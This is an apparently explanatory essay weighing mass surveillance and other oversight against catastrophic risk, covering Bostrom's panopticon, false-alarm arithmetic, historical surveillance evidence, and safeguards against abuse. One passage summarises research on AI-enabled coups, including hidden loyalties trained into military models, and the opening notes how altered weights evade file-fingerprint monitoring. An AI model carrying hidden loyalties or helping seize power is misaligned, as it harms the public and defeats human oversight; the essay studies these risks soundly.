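Finding a forbidden AI model would be harder than finding a forbidden photograph. Changing a few of the model's numbers would give its file a new fingerprint without noticeably changing what the model can do. The monitor could instead check for heavy use of the graphics chip, but video games cause that too. A determined user could also keep an old computer offline. To close these gaps, manufacturers would have to sell only computers that refuse unapproved programs, as games consoles do. That would affect everybody who writes software, and a monitor that could read the screen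 would also expose users' bank details and medical letters.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Even perfect monitoring of computers would not detect someone assembling a weapon from household materials at home, so the last step is to watch everyone all the time. Bostrom calls his version the High-tech Panopticon, after an eighteenth-century prison design in which one guard could see every inmate.

"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" describes a hypothetical "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously sends encrypted video and sound to remote computers, where software classifies what the wearer is doing with their hands and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the system passes the recording to a "patriot monitoring station", a huge office complex staffed around the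 clock. A "freedom officer" there can speak to the wearer, ask for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles.

The names are deliberately Orwellian. Bostrom adds protections, including software that blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. People and AI also watch the officers. He also suggests sending anonymised recordings to 100 random citizens and alerting the authorities if at least ten of them think it necessary. In a milder version, only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" would wear the tag. That would spare nearly everyone, but would work only if the authorities already knew whom to list.

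Bostrom does not estimate what the system would cost. He says that if it cost around $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. When his paper appeared in 2019, there were about 7.7 billion people, so the bill would have been

7.7 billion × $140 ≈ $1.08 trillion.

Whether this was less than 1 per cent depends on how one measures world GDP. Economists can convert each country's output into dollars at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity, which gives a larger total because it adjusts for a dollar buying more in poor countries. The figures below are rounded.

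| Year | Measure | World GDP | Cost at $140 each | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Market exchange rates | $88 trillion | $1.08 trillion | 1.2% |
| 2019 | Purchasing power parity | $135 trillion | $1.08 trillion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | Market exchange rates | $117 trillion | $1.15 trillion | 0.98% |
| 2025 | Purchasing power parity | $206 trillion | $1.15 trillion | 0.6% |

His claim was therefore true in 2019 only with GDP measured at purchasing power parity. By 2025 it was barely true at market exchange rates too, but only because inflation had raised GDP in dollars while the $140 stayed the same. Adjusted for American inflation, the $140 becomes about $176 and the share returns to 1.2 per cent.

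Purchasing power parity is a reasonable measure for officers' wages, which are lower in poor countries, but it is less suitable for cameras and chips, which cost much the same everywhere. In India, $140 at purchasing power parity is only about $35 at the market rate, and that $35 would have to cover the tag, the data and the staff.

The budget also limits how much monitoring human officers could do. If half of the $140 paid for officers earning $20,000 a year, there would be one officer for every 286 people. A station that never closes needs about four officers to fill each post, so each officer on duty would be responsible for about 1,200 people, and software would have to do almost all the monitoring.

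Bostrom thinks the system would plausibly save money at this price, because it could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime. The United States spent about $940 per person on police, courts and prisons in 2017, so cutting that by 15 per cent would pay for the tags. The poorest countries spend far less than $140 per person on all three combined, so they could not recover the cost this way. Somebody else would have to pay for their tags, since Bostrom argues that no country could be left unmonitored if a single release of a pathogen could kill billions.

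## Would monitoring everyone find the dangerous few?

A government that could afford to watch everyone would still have to pick out a few attackers from an enormous number of innocent people. Even very accurate software would wrongly flag many of those innocent people.

In an illustrative case, an AI service has 1 billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning mass harm, matching Bostrom's guess of one person in a million. Software scans every conversation and flags 99 per cent of the plotters and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. Staff then review the flags and uphold 90 per cent of the correct ones and 1 per cent of the false ones.

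| Stage | Plotters | Innocent people | Innocent people per plotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 1 million |
| After the software | 990 | 1 million | 1,010 |
| After human review | 891 | 10,000 | 11 |

The software is right about 99.9 per cent of users, yet a person it flags has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of being a plotter. After the review, 891 of the remaining 10,900 or so people are plotters, which is about 8 per cent. Each stage multiplies the odds by the share of plotters it keeps, divided by the share of innocent people it keeps:

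(1 / 1,000,000) × (99 / 0.1) × (90 / 1) ≈ 1 / 11.

False alarms on this scale don't make monitoring impossible. At ten minutes each, about 100 full-time staff could review a million alarms in a year. If one officer then spent a month on each remaining person, the investigations would need about 900 officers, and many police forces are much larger than that.

But the example judges each user only once. If the software made a fresh judgement every week, with the same error rate, it would raise about 52 million false alarms a year. If those mistakes fell at random, the share of innocent users flagged at least once would be

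1 − 0.999⁵² ≈ 5 per cent,

or about 50 million people. In practice many of the mistakes would probably fall on the same people again and again, such as crime writers and virologists.

### A hundred innocent people for every plotter

Bostrom predicts that after attackers had ruined a few great cities, the public would probably support "incarcerating a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter". He doesn't say the public would be right. In the example, the software's list has ten times as many innocent people per plotter as this, and the list left after human review has one-ninth as many.

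The reviewed list still misses 109 plotters. If each could destroy a city, the system would have failed. Reviewers could miss fewer plotters by clearing fewer suspects. If they kept 99 per cent of the true alarms and 10 per cent of the false ones, they would miss only 20 plotters, but 100,000 innocent people would remain on the list. That is 102 innocent people for every plotter found, almost exactly the ratio in Bostrom's prediction.

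He also mentions a policy of locking up anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, has more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. This policy would imprison everyone on the first reviewed list, including 10,000 innocent people. It would not imprison people flagged only by the software, because just 0.1 per cent of its alarms are correct, which is below the threshold.

How many false alarms a society should tolerate depends on what happens to the people flagged. A DNA supplier can tolerate many, because an innocent customer only has to answer some questions and wait for the order. It might be reasonable to question a thousand innocent people for each plotter found, but not to arrest that many.

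### How to get better odds

Watching fewer people improves the ratio only if a larger share of them are plotters. The table shows results for three groups, using the original software and reviewers.

| People monitored | Plotters among them | Plotters found | Innocent people left after review | Plotters missed, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 billion users | 1,000 | 891 | 10,000 | 109 |
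| 1 million chosen at random | 1 | 1 | 10 | 999 |
| 1 million who took an unusual preparatory step | 500 | 446 | 10 | 554 |

The last row assumes that half of the plotters do something observable that few other people do, such as trying to order part of a dangerous virus. Plotters then outnumber innocent people on the final list by more than forty to one. But more than half of the plotters escape detection, because they never take that step or take it where nobody is monitoring.

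According to Bostrom, whether anyone can intercept an attack in time depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are and whether they look different from permitted behaviour. An order for viral DNA is easier to intercept because it takes days to fill, passes through a supplier and is unusual. Asking a chatbot how viruses spread is harder to recognise as preparation for an attack, because thousands of students ask the same thing.

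Investigators can also combine signals, for example by looking only at flagged users who have bought certain laboratory equipment. If half of the 990 flagged plotters and one in 10,000 of the flagged innocent people have bought it, 495 plotters and 100 innocent people remain. But a second signal helps much less when the same innocent explanation accounts for both. Software that looks for talk of pathogens will flag many biologists, who buy laboratory equipment for their work. If 5 per cent of the flagged innocent people had bought the equipment, 50,000 of them would remain.

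### Can software recognise a plan?

Nobody has shown that a system can detect plotters as accurately as the example assumes. According to TechCentral.ie, Fazl Barez doubts that current systems can tell a novelist from a murderer, and he sees the same difficulty with a scientist who studies dangerous pathogens for safety reasons. False alarms of this kind would fall on the people who develop vaccines.

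Measuring what share of plotters such software catches would also be very hard. A company can estimate its false alarms from millions of ordinary conversations, but it would need the conversations of hundreds of real plotters to confirm that it catches 99 per cent of them, and very few people have ever attempted mass murder on this scale. The company could ask its staff to pose as plotters, though they might not write the way a real attacker would.

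Real attackers would also try to avoid detection. If half of the 1,000 plotters moved to an open-weight model on their own computers, the system would find about 446 plotters, and the list would still include 10,000 innocent people. The ratio would double to 22 innocent people per plotter found.

Police use of facial recognition suggests that better technology can greatly reduce false alarms when the task is well defined. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, police software produced 2,470 possible matches with wanted people, of which 2,297 were wrong. In London, police cameras scanned more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025 and raised ten false alerts. In both cases, the software compared faces with photographs of particular people, but it has no similar reference for judging the intentions of someone the police have never heard of.

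### What telephone records achieved

The US National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of a large share of Americans' telephone calls for years after the attacks of September 2001. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. An analyst began with a number that the agency had reason to link to terrorism, then looked up the numbers in contact with it, their contacts, and the contacts of those. If each number had 75 new contacts, these three steps would reach

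75³ ≈ 420,000 numbers.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US government agency, reviewed the programme in January 2014. It had access to classified briefings and examined a handful of investigations in detail. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The records also had not directly helped anyone discover an unknown terrorist plot, according to the summary in Free Government Information. The board recommended ending the programme, though two of its five members dissented.

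The government had every reason to show the board its best cases, so this is good evidence that the programme had achieved very little. It is weaker evidence about what such records could achieve, because serious plots are rare and a few years may pass without one that the records would have exposed. One of the dissenters, Rachel Brand, argued that a preventive programme should be judged over a longer period. But a narrower successor did little better. It cost about $100 million between 2015 and 2019, and only twice gave the FBI information it did not already have.

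The NSA began searches from only about 300 phone numbers a year, while Britain's domestic security service, MI5, made 20,042 applications to consult a comparable collection in 2015. The American result therefore doesn't prove that every collection of this kind is useless. It also doesn't show whether software that reads what people write would work, because the NSA programme started with people already under suspicion and looked only at whom they called.

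### What cameras achieved

Theft is common enough that researchers can measure the effect of surveillance much more precisely. *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 76 studies from 40 years of research on security cameras. Crime fell by 13 per cent in places with cameras compared with places without them. The College of Policing's *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)* breaks down this figure.

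| Type of crime or place | Number of studies | Change with cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Car parks | 8 | 37% less crime |
| Drug crime | 6 | 20% less |
| Vehicle crime | 23 | 14% less |
| Property crime | 22 | 14% less |
| Residential areas | 16 | 12% less |
| Town and city centres | 33 | No significant effect |
| Violent crime | 29 | No significant effect |

Camera schemes reduced crime by 15 per cent when someone watched the pictures live, while schemes without active monitoring had no significant effect. Only 6 of the 50 studies that checked found signs that crime had moved to neighbouring areas. Crime fell by 34 per cent where cameras were combined with several other measures, such as better lighting and fences, but those measures may explain part of the fall.

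This is good evidence that surveillance can reduce ordinary crime. None of the studies tested why, but the most obvious explanation is that thieves fear getting caught. Punishment does not deter the people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, and the studies of violent crime give little reason to think cameras would. To stop them, somebody has to recognise their preparations and intervene, and the College of Policing summary does not cover whether cameras help to detect crimes. In July 2005, cameras filmed four men travelling to London to bomb its transport system. The recordings helped the police to identify the men, but only after the bombs had killed 52 people.

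### What people stop reading

Monitoring can also affect people it never flags. If they think somebody is watching, they may give up lawful reading or speech, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Bostrom himself warns that people who believe everything they say is on the record might become more guarded and conventional.

It became possible to measure this in June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had provided about the agency's internet surveillance. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, compared monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles before and after the news, from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles matched terrorism terms, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", on a government list for monitoring social media. Penney used an interrupted time series, which estimates how far the later figures depart from the earlier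 trend.

When the news broke in June 2013, views dropped by just under 25 per cent, excluding the article on Hamas, whose readership surged during two wars in Gaza. Views of the other articles had been rising by about 41,000 a month before the news, and afterwards they fell by about 26,000 a month.

English Wikipedia as a whole also lost about 15 per cent of its traffic in June 2013, so only about ten percentage points of the drop need another explanation. Penney also looked at articles that were unlikely to worry anyone. Views of those about infrastructure, such as "bridge", fell by only 2 per cent. Views of those about security agencies fell by 19 per cent in one version of the analysis and 7 per cent in another, though neither fall was statistically significant.

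Fear of surveillance is a plausible explanation for the remaining drop, but the study can't prove it. Everyone could read the same news, so there was no unaffected group of readers for comparison. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have drawn extra readers to articles about terrorism that spring, making the later fall look larger. Page views also don't show who stopped reading.

Penney also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). He takes this as a sign that people would avoid the topics, but the average is below the middle of the scale. It fits better with a modest effect, in which only a minority avoids the topics.

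### Do AI users hold back?

People tell chatbots things they would never look up in an encyclopedia, so monitoring chatbots could have a stronger effect than monitoring encyclopedia use. The evidence so far comes mainly from small studies of the worries users report.

*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) examined how women use chatbots to ask about sexual and reproductive health. Many thought chatbots were a greater risk to their privacy than search engines or period-tracking apps, and some feared surveillance and prosecution. They still gave the chatbots sensitive details, partly because the follow-up questions made them feel they were talking to someone attentive. OpenAI says it scans conversations and refers some to the police, although the researchers saw no evidence that popular chatbots such as ChatGPT proactively monitor their users.

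In *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026), seven participants worried about how companies monitored and used their data. One was afraid of "being reported" for expressing political dissatisfaction. *Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026) describes Chinese women with an AI boyfriend on the app Soul who found out that hidden software was checking their intimate conversations.

We can't tell from these studies how many people keep quiet as a result, and the American women's behaviour suggests that not everyone who worries does so. AI companies could find out much more. OpenAI, for example, could check whether conversations about suicide, drugs or abortion became less common after it disclosed its police referrals in 2025. TechCentral.ie reports concern that continuous monitoring could discourage people from using chatbots for mental health support. If it did, the system would also miss some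 of the distressed people it was meant to identify.

### What informers did to East Germany

The harm may last long after the monitoring stops. In the 1980s about one in a hundred East Germans was an informer for the Stasi, the secret police. Informers kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) investigated whether places with more informers did worse after German reunification in 1990.

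A simple comparison would be misleading, because the Stasi might have recruited more informers in places that were already troubled. East Germany's central government decided nearly all policy, but each Stasi district office had its own approach to surveillance, so neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border could be alike in most respects but have very different numbers of informers. The three economists compared such counties. To reduce the influence of local conditions further, they used only the part of the difference in informer numbers that they could predict from the number of informers elsewhere in each district.

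In places where the density of informers was one standard deviation higher (a little over a third of the average density), people scored 0.1 standard deviations lower on trust in strangers. They earned 84 euros a month less and spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed. They were less interested in politics and less likely to intend to vote. Lower educational attainment seems to explain much of the economic effect.

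The results depend on the assumption that nothing else important changed at the district borders. This is plausible, because the districts had almost no power over policy and the government had drawn their boundaries without much system. The effects were also larger where a border had split an old province with a shared culture, which makes older regional differences an unlikely explanation. But the study compares places with more and fewer informers, so its results don't measure how much surveillance harmed East Germany as a whole. In a press release from ZEW, the research institute that published the paper, Sebastian Siegloch said that the effects were still noticeable two decades after the end of East Germany but were shrinking from one generation to the next.

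It is hard to say how far this applies to AI. The Stasi served a dictatorship, and under it people learned that a friend might be an informer. Someone who learns that software scans their messages may lose trust in the company or the government without becoming suspicious of the neighbours. East Germany is a closer guide to measures under which people are asked to report on one another, as colleagues are in the American nuclear weapons programme. That programme covers only people who chose the work, whereas a similar duty on the whole public would reach into families and friendships, as the Stasi's informers did.

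## What would stop the overseers from abusing their powers?

The Stasi worked for an existing dictatorship, but surveillance built by a democracy could also be abused. A system able to find and stop every would-be mass murderer could do the same to every dissident, because both tasks involve learning what people do in private and intervening before they act. A later government could use the system to stay in power permanently. This is the gravest objection to greater oversight, because such a tyranny might do as much harm as the catastrophe the system was meant to prevent.

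### Could a tyranny last for ever?

The economist Bryan Caplan examined this danger in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the main ones did not last long. Caplan thinks this was largely luck. Only military defeat removed the Nazis, while Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, even as millions starved. Their regimes softened under successors who were unwilling to continue the sacrifices, partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier.

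A totalitarian regime could shut out the rest of the world, but it would then fall behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals, so it could stagnate safely. Caplan therefore worries much more about world government than about surveillance. Better surveillance would help a regime root out dissent, but the later Soviet leaders kept their country in fear by jailing only a few thousand people a year. A regime might need brain scans, not just cameras, to expose a secret sceptic who says all the right things and rises to the top of the party.

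He estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000 more. He lowers this to 0.1 per cent if the number of countries doesn't fall, and raises it to 25 per cent if only one country remains. He admits that these are guesses. They imply that a country that monitored its own citizens would add little to the risk of a permanent world tyranny while other countries stayed free, though its own people could still suffer for decades.

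Tyranny can also make other disasters more likely, because people are afraid to report bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A scientist who feared the secret police might hide a laboratory accident.

### Coups without soldiers

Caplan's successors and sceptics were human beings, but in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider what could happen if AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials. Until now, anyone who wanted to seize power has needed many people to cooperate. Bostrom notes that the hardliners who tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. But elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

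Davidson and colleagues describe several ways AI could remove this obstacle. A president could replace officials with AI systems that obey him personally. A developer could train a hidden loyalty into a model that the army later adopts. A few people could also gain exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. Nobody has carried out such a coup, and it would require more reliable AI than exists today. But loyal AI systems would weaken Caplan's main reason for hope, because they would not lose faith in the regime.

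Caplan doubts that a country could use a breakthrough in AI to subjugate the world, because modern communications would let others copy it too soon. The short lag between closed and open-weight models supports his view. But licensing, chip controls and limits on publishing models are all meant to stop others from catching up, so they could give a few people the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear.

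One proposal is to direct more of the oversight at powerful people. Developers would test models for hidden loyalties and give several independent bodies access to the most capable ones. Armies would buy AI from more than one supplier, and no single person would command enough military AI to seize power.

### What Chinese police bought after protests

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of facial recognition in China, provides evidence that AI helps rulers to control people. The study combined records of local unrest with data on government purchases and the software that AI companies registered. The data included 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

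After unrest, local police bought more facial recognition, mostly in the following quarter. They also bought sharper cameras. Forces that had bought more of the technology later hired fewer officers and moved towards skilled desk jobs.

It is harder to tell whether the technology reduced protest, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues solved this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but which police can't control. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in places where the police already had more AI. AI that other government departments had bought had no such effect.

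The purchases also helped the industry. Within two years of a first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company produced 48.6 per cent more software products, including commercial ones. Its chance of starting to export tripled.

Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI. Their records of unrest also come from news reports, so censorship could make the technology look more effective than it is. Still, their result is a reason to worry that even imperfect surveillance could do harm. Protesters are easier to find than a poisoner working alone at home because they gather in public and show their faces, so a system that fails to stop the poisoner may still be able to suppress protests.

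### A contact-tracing app in a murder case

Powers can also expand even when no one plans to abuse them. In March 2020 Singapore launched TraceTogether, an app that recorded which phones had been close to each other, so that officials could trace people exposed to Covid. Ministers promised they would use the data only for contact tracing. By January 2021 nearly four in five residents had joined. The government then acknowledged that the ordinary law on criminal investigations let the police demand the data, and that they had already done so in a murder case. The minister who had made the promise said he had not thought of that law.

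After a public outcry, parliament limited police use of the data to investigations of seven kinds of serious crime. The government retired the system in 2023 and said it would delete the data, except the data from the murder case. The outcome was fairly good, but the legal limit came only after most of the population had joined.

### When is the risk worth taking?

The trade-off can be written as an inequality. Oversight is worth having only if

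catastrophe risk removed × harm of catastrophe > tyranny risk added × harm of tyranny.

This leaves out money, chilling effects and everyday benefits such as less crime. The table applies it to two sets of invented numbers, with risks measured over a century.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe risk without oversight | 10% | 2% |
| Catastrophe risk with oversight | 4% | 1% |
| Tyranny risk without oversight | 2% | 2% |
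| Tyranny risk with oversight | 4% | 4% |
| Harm of catastrophe | 100 | 100 |
| Harm of tyranny | 100 | 300 |
| Expected harm removed | 0.06 × 100 = 6 | 0.01 × 100 = 1 |
| Expected harm added | 0.02 × 100 = 2 | 0.02 × 300 = 6 |
| Worth having? | Yes | No |

A reasonable person could hold either set of views. Caplan suggests that endless totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. Someone else might reply that extinction is worse because it is permanent, while people can overthrow a tyrant.

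Nobody can now estimate how much monitoring would reduce the risk of catastrophe or increase the risk of tyranny. The reduction depends on whether an easy means of mass killing exists and how many attackers the monitoring would catch, and both are unknown. The increase is hard to estimate because history offers only a handful of totalitarian regimes, and Caplan says the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc amounts to roughly one data point. Monitoring could even reduce the risk of tyranny if, as Bostrom suggests, a careful system built in calm times prevented a worse one built in a panic. How bad each outcome would be is a moral judgement that no data could settle.

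The inequality is more useful for comparing particular measures. Screening DNA orders adds almost no risk of tyranny, so even a small reduction in catastrophe risk justifies it. Bostrom's "freedom tags", the cameras everyone would wear, would add much more risk of tyranny. Their benefit should also be judged only by how much they reduce the catastrophe risk that remains after measures involving suppliers, laboratories and vaccines.

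Caplan would prefer freedom for individuals and heavy scrutiny for governments, which is almost the reverse of the claim that the public needs more oversight. He was writing about genetic engineering, brain research and life extension, where one person's choice rarely endangers many others. His case for individual freedom is less convincing for pathogens, but his case for scrutinising governments applies to any overseer.

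### Judges, deadlines and inspectors

A warrant requires investigators to convince a judge before they search. Between 1979 and 2012, the American court that approves surveillance of suspected foreign agents refused 11 of nearly 34,000 applications. It refused so few partly because officials rewrite or withdraw weak applications. But the court normally hears only the government's side. Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had no lawyer at the hearings to point out mistakes in the applications to monitor him. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in them.

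A warrant also requires a suspect, and there isn't one yet when everyone is scanned. A law could instead hide the names of flagged people until a judge agreed to reveal them. In the earlier example of a chatbot with a billion users, judges would have to rule on the nearly 11,000 people left after human review, a heavy but not impossible workload.

An expiry date forces a legislature to vote again if it wants to keep a power. The US Congress set one section of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then repeatedly extended it. For years the public did not know that the government was using this section to collect telephone records in bulk, so the votes were a poor test of whether people accepted the practice. The expiry date became useful once Edward Snowden exposed the programme in 2013. Congress then restricted the programme, and the section lapsed in March 2020.

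Independent inspectors can supply that knowledge if they have access to secret files and don't depend too much on the agency they inspect. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board did this when it reported that the telephone programme had achieved very little. But in January 2025 Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving it with one member, too few to start new investigations.

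### Logs and divided keys

Engineers can make some abuses harder to hide. In a tamper-evident log, the computer records every search and adds a short code calculated from that entry and the previous code. If an officer later deletes a search for his former wife, every code after it changes. A court or newspaper that has kept a copy of the latest code can detect the deletion.

A log can't show whether a search had a good reason, and it won't deter anyone if no one reads it. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general told the Senate about 12 cases of deliberate misuse since 2003. In several, employees had spied on partners or former partners. Some cases came to light only because the employee confessed.

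Divided control prevents one person from acting alone. Cryptographers can split a key among five people so that any three can unlock a file and any two learn nothing. Suppose each keyholder has a 10 per cent chance of agreeing to an improper request. If they decide independently, the chance that at least three agree is

0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001 ≈ 0.9 per cent.

If one president appoints all five keyholders and they always vote together, the chance returns to 10 per cent. The protection depends on the keyholders being independent, and no software can guarantee that they are.

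### Answering one question and no others

Under structured transparency, an overseer learns the answer to one agreed question and nothing else. With a bomb-sniffing dog, for example, an officer learns whether a bag may contain a bomb but not which books are in it. Bostrom suggests that a surveillance system could combine this with divided control, requiring permission from several independent parties and showing each official only the information needed for a decision.

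DNA screening shows how this can work. A vaccine company wants to keep its designs secret. The list of dangerous sequences should also stay secret, because it could guide an attacker. SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation, offers suppliers a system that protects both. In simplified form, a query has five steps:

1. The supplier's computer cuts the order into short overlapping pieces and turns each into a number.
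2. It disguises each number by raising it to a random power.
3. It sends the disguised numbers to several key servers. Each server holds one part of a secret key, applies its part and returns the result.
4. The supplier's computer combines the results and removes its own disguise, which leaves a code that depends on the whole key.
5. A database compares this code with the codes of dangerous sequences, which its operators made with the same key, and reports any match.

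A toy version uses remainders after division by 23. Suppose one piece of the order becomes the number 4 and the random power is 3. The computer calculates 4³ = 64 and sends the remainder, 18. Two key servers hold the numbers 2 and 3. One returns the remainder of 18², which is 2, and the other returns the remainder of 18³, which is 13. The supplier multiplies these to get 26, which leaves a remainder of 3. Raising this to the fourth power undoes the disguise and gives 81, which leaves a remainder of 12.

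The whole key is 2 + 3 = 5, so the database's code for the same piece is the remainder of 4⁵ = 1,024, which is also 12, and the codes match. The key servers received only 18, which could also have come from another piece and a different random power. Real systems use numbers with dozens of digits, so nobody can find the key by trying every possibility.

| Participant | Learns | Does not learn |
|---|---|---|
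| Supplier | The order, the customer and any match | The rest of the list |
| Key servers | Which supplier is asking, and roughly how long the order is | The sequence, or whether it matched |
| Database | Which listed danger matched, if any | The sequences of harmless pieces |

The secrecy has limits. The database can detect when two orders contain the same piece. A dishonest supplier could also discover what is on the list by testing guesses one at a time, so the operators have to limit the number of queries.

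The secret list creates a more serious problem because suppliers can't check that it contains only dangerous sequences. A government could add a gene to find out who was studying it. Security researchers objected to Apple's plan to scan photographs for the same reason. An independent committee could inspect the list, but the public would then have to trust the committee.

DNA screening is also an unusually easy case, because comparing codes can establish exactly whether a sequence matches a known danger. No such comparison can establish whether a person is planning an attack, and a system for detecting that would need information about much more of the person's life.

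O'Gara and colleagues hope that secure chips will let auditors evaluate an AI company's models without direct access to the weights, which would give spies fewer chances to steal them.

### Watching the watchers

The writer David Brin proposed a different remedy in *The Transparent Society* (1998). He describes two cities with cameras on every street. In one, only the police see the pictures. In the other, any citizen can look through any camera, including those inside police headquarters. Brin argues that cameras are coming anyway and that laws against them would mainly stop ordinary people from watching, because the powerful would find ways around them. He would therefore let everyone watch everyone, and especially let citizens watch officials.

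Experience with phone cameras supports part of this. In May 2020 the Minneapolis police first said George Floyd had died after a "medical incident". A teenager's video showed an officer kneeling on Floyd's neck for about nine minutes, and a jury later convicted the officer of murder.

The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in 2008 that mutual transparency does not make people equally powerful. A police officer who learns your name can arrest you, while you can do little with the officer's name. Letting neighbours watch one another could also worsen a danger Bostrom mentions, that an intolerant majority will use surveillance to impose its views on everyone else. And the authorities could not publish everything they saw, because a recording of someone making a simple weapon would teach others to make it.

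Brin's idea works better if citizens can see how the government uses its powers but can't see into one another's lives. A government could publish how many people it searched, under which power and with what result.

### A system on standby

All these safeguards depend on a government willing to obey them. The standby system that Bostrom discusses, built in advance but left mostly switched off, is a good test because its safeguards would have to last through many changes of government. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines cameras in every home that the authorities may switch on only with a warrant. Sanchez argues that even if officials respected the law for years, the cameras would be hard to dismantle and too useful to anyone who later wanted to misuse them. Bostrom calls this danger "turnkey totalitarianism". He thinks clever design could make such a system "somewhat resistant"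 to other uses, but leaves open how likely this is in practice.

| Safeguard | How a government could defeat it | Would outsiders notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Warrants | Change the law or appoint compliant judges | Usually |
| Expiry dates | Win another vote | Yes |
| Independent inspectors | Dismiss them or leave posts empty | Yes |
| Tamper-proof logs | Search through a system that keeps no log | Perhaps not |
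| Divided keys | Replace or threaten enough keyholders | If one of them speaks out |
| Structured transparency | Change the secret list or the software | Perhaps not |

None of these safeguards would stop a determined government that controlled parliament, the courts and the police. But the safeguards can force such a government to act openly or involve more people, which gives opponents time and evidence. This helps while a country still has free elections, independent judges and a free press.

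Before the Second World War, Dutch towns recorded each resident's religion in registers kept for ordinary administration. After invading in 1940, the Germans used these registers, together with a compulsory registration of Jews, to find people to deport. About three-quarters of the country's 140,000 Jews were murdered. In March 1943 resistance members set fire to the Amsterdam registry but destroyed only about 15 per cent of its records. Historians disagree about how much the registers contributed to the death toll, but warrants and inspectors could not have kept the records from the occupiers.

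A standby system is also hard to protect from abuse because it is meant to let the authorities respond to a new danger within days or even hours. It may start too late if a judge, a parliamentary committee and three keyholders have to approve its activation, but if one official can activate it within an hour, the leader of a coup can too.

How much harm abuse could do depends on what the system monitors. A government that seized the DNA screening servers and their keys might learn which genes some laboratories were ordering. If it seized a network of freedom tags, it could watch every meeting of the opposition from the first day.

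## Why is such oversight hard to pass in a democracy?

Congress has so far given federal officials very few powers over AI developers, and safeguards against abuse matter only once there are powers to abuse. In 2026 most American voters were worried about AI, the heads of leading AI companies asked for some government supervision, and the party more in favor of regulation won a large election victory. Yet by early December Congress had passed no law on the catastrophic risks of AI, and its members disagreed about what such a law should contain.

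### The midterm elections

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reports that they took seven Senate seats from the Republicans, including those in Texas, Kansas and South Carolina. From January they will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

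These majorities are too small to pass a law alone. Under Senate rules, a minority can block most bills unless 60 senators vote to end debate. If a bill passes, the president can veto it, and Congress can override the veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. The table assumes that everyone votes and that every Democrat supports the bill.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
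|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Democrats may be able to win over four Republican senators. Ted Cruz, the outgoing Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Finding the eleven needed to override a veto would be much harder, so a statute probably needs President Trump's consent. He has repeatedly said that AI needs little regulation. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that he has encouraged "self-policing" and sees the industry as driving the stock market. Shortly before the election he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if the Democrats won,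 but added that he would probably make deals at some point.

A deal is most likely on a bill the government needs, such as a yearly spending bill. In November, members of both parties were trying to add limits on AI chip exports to the annual defence bill. Congress could pass AI safety rules the same way, though the public would have little chance to examine rules that negotiators settled in the last days of a session.

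### What worried the voters?

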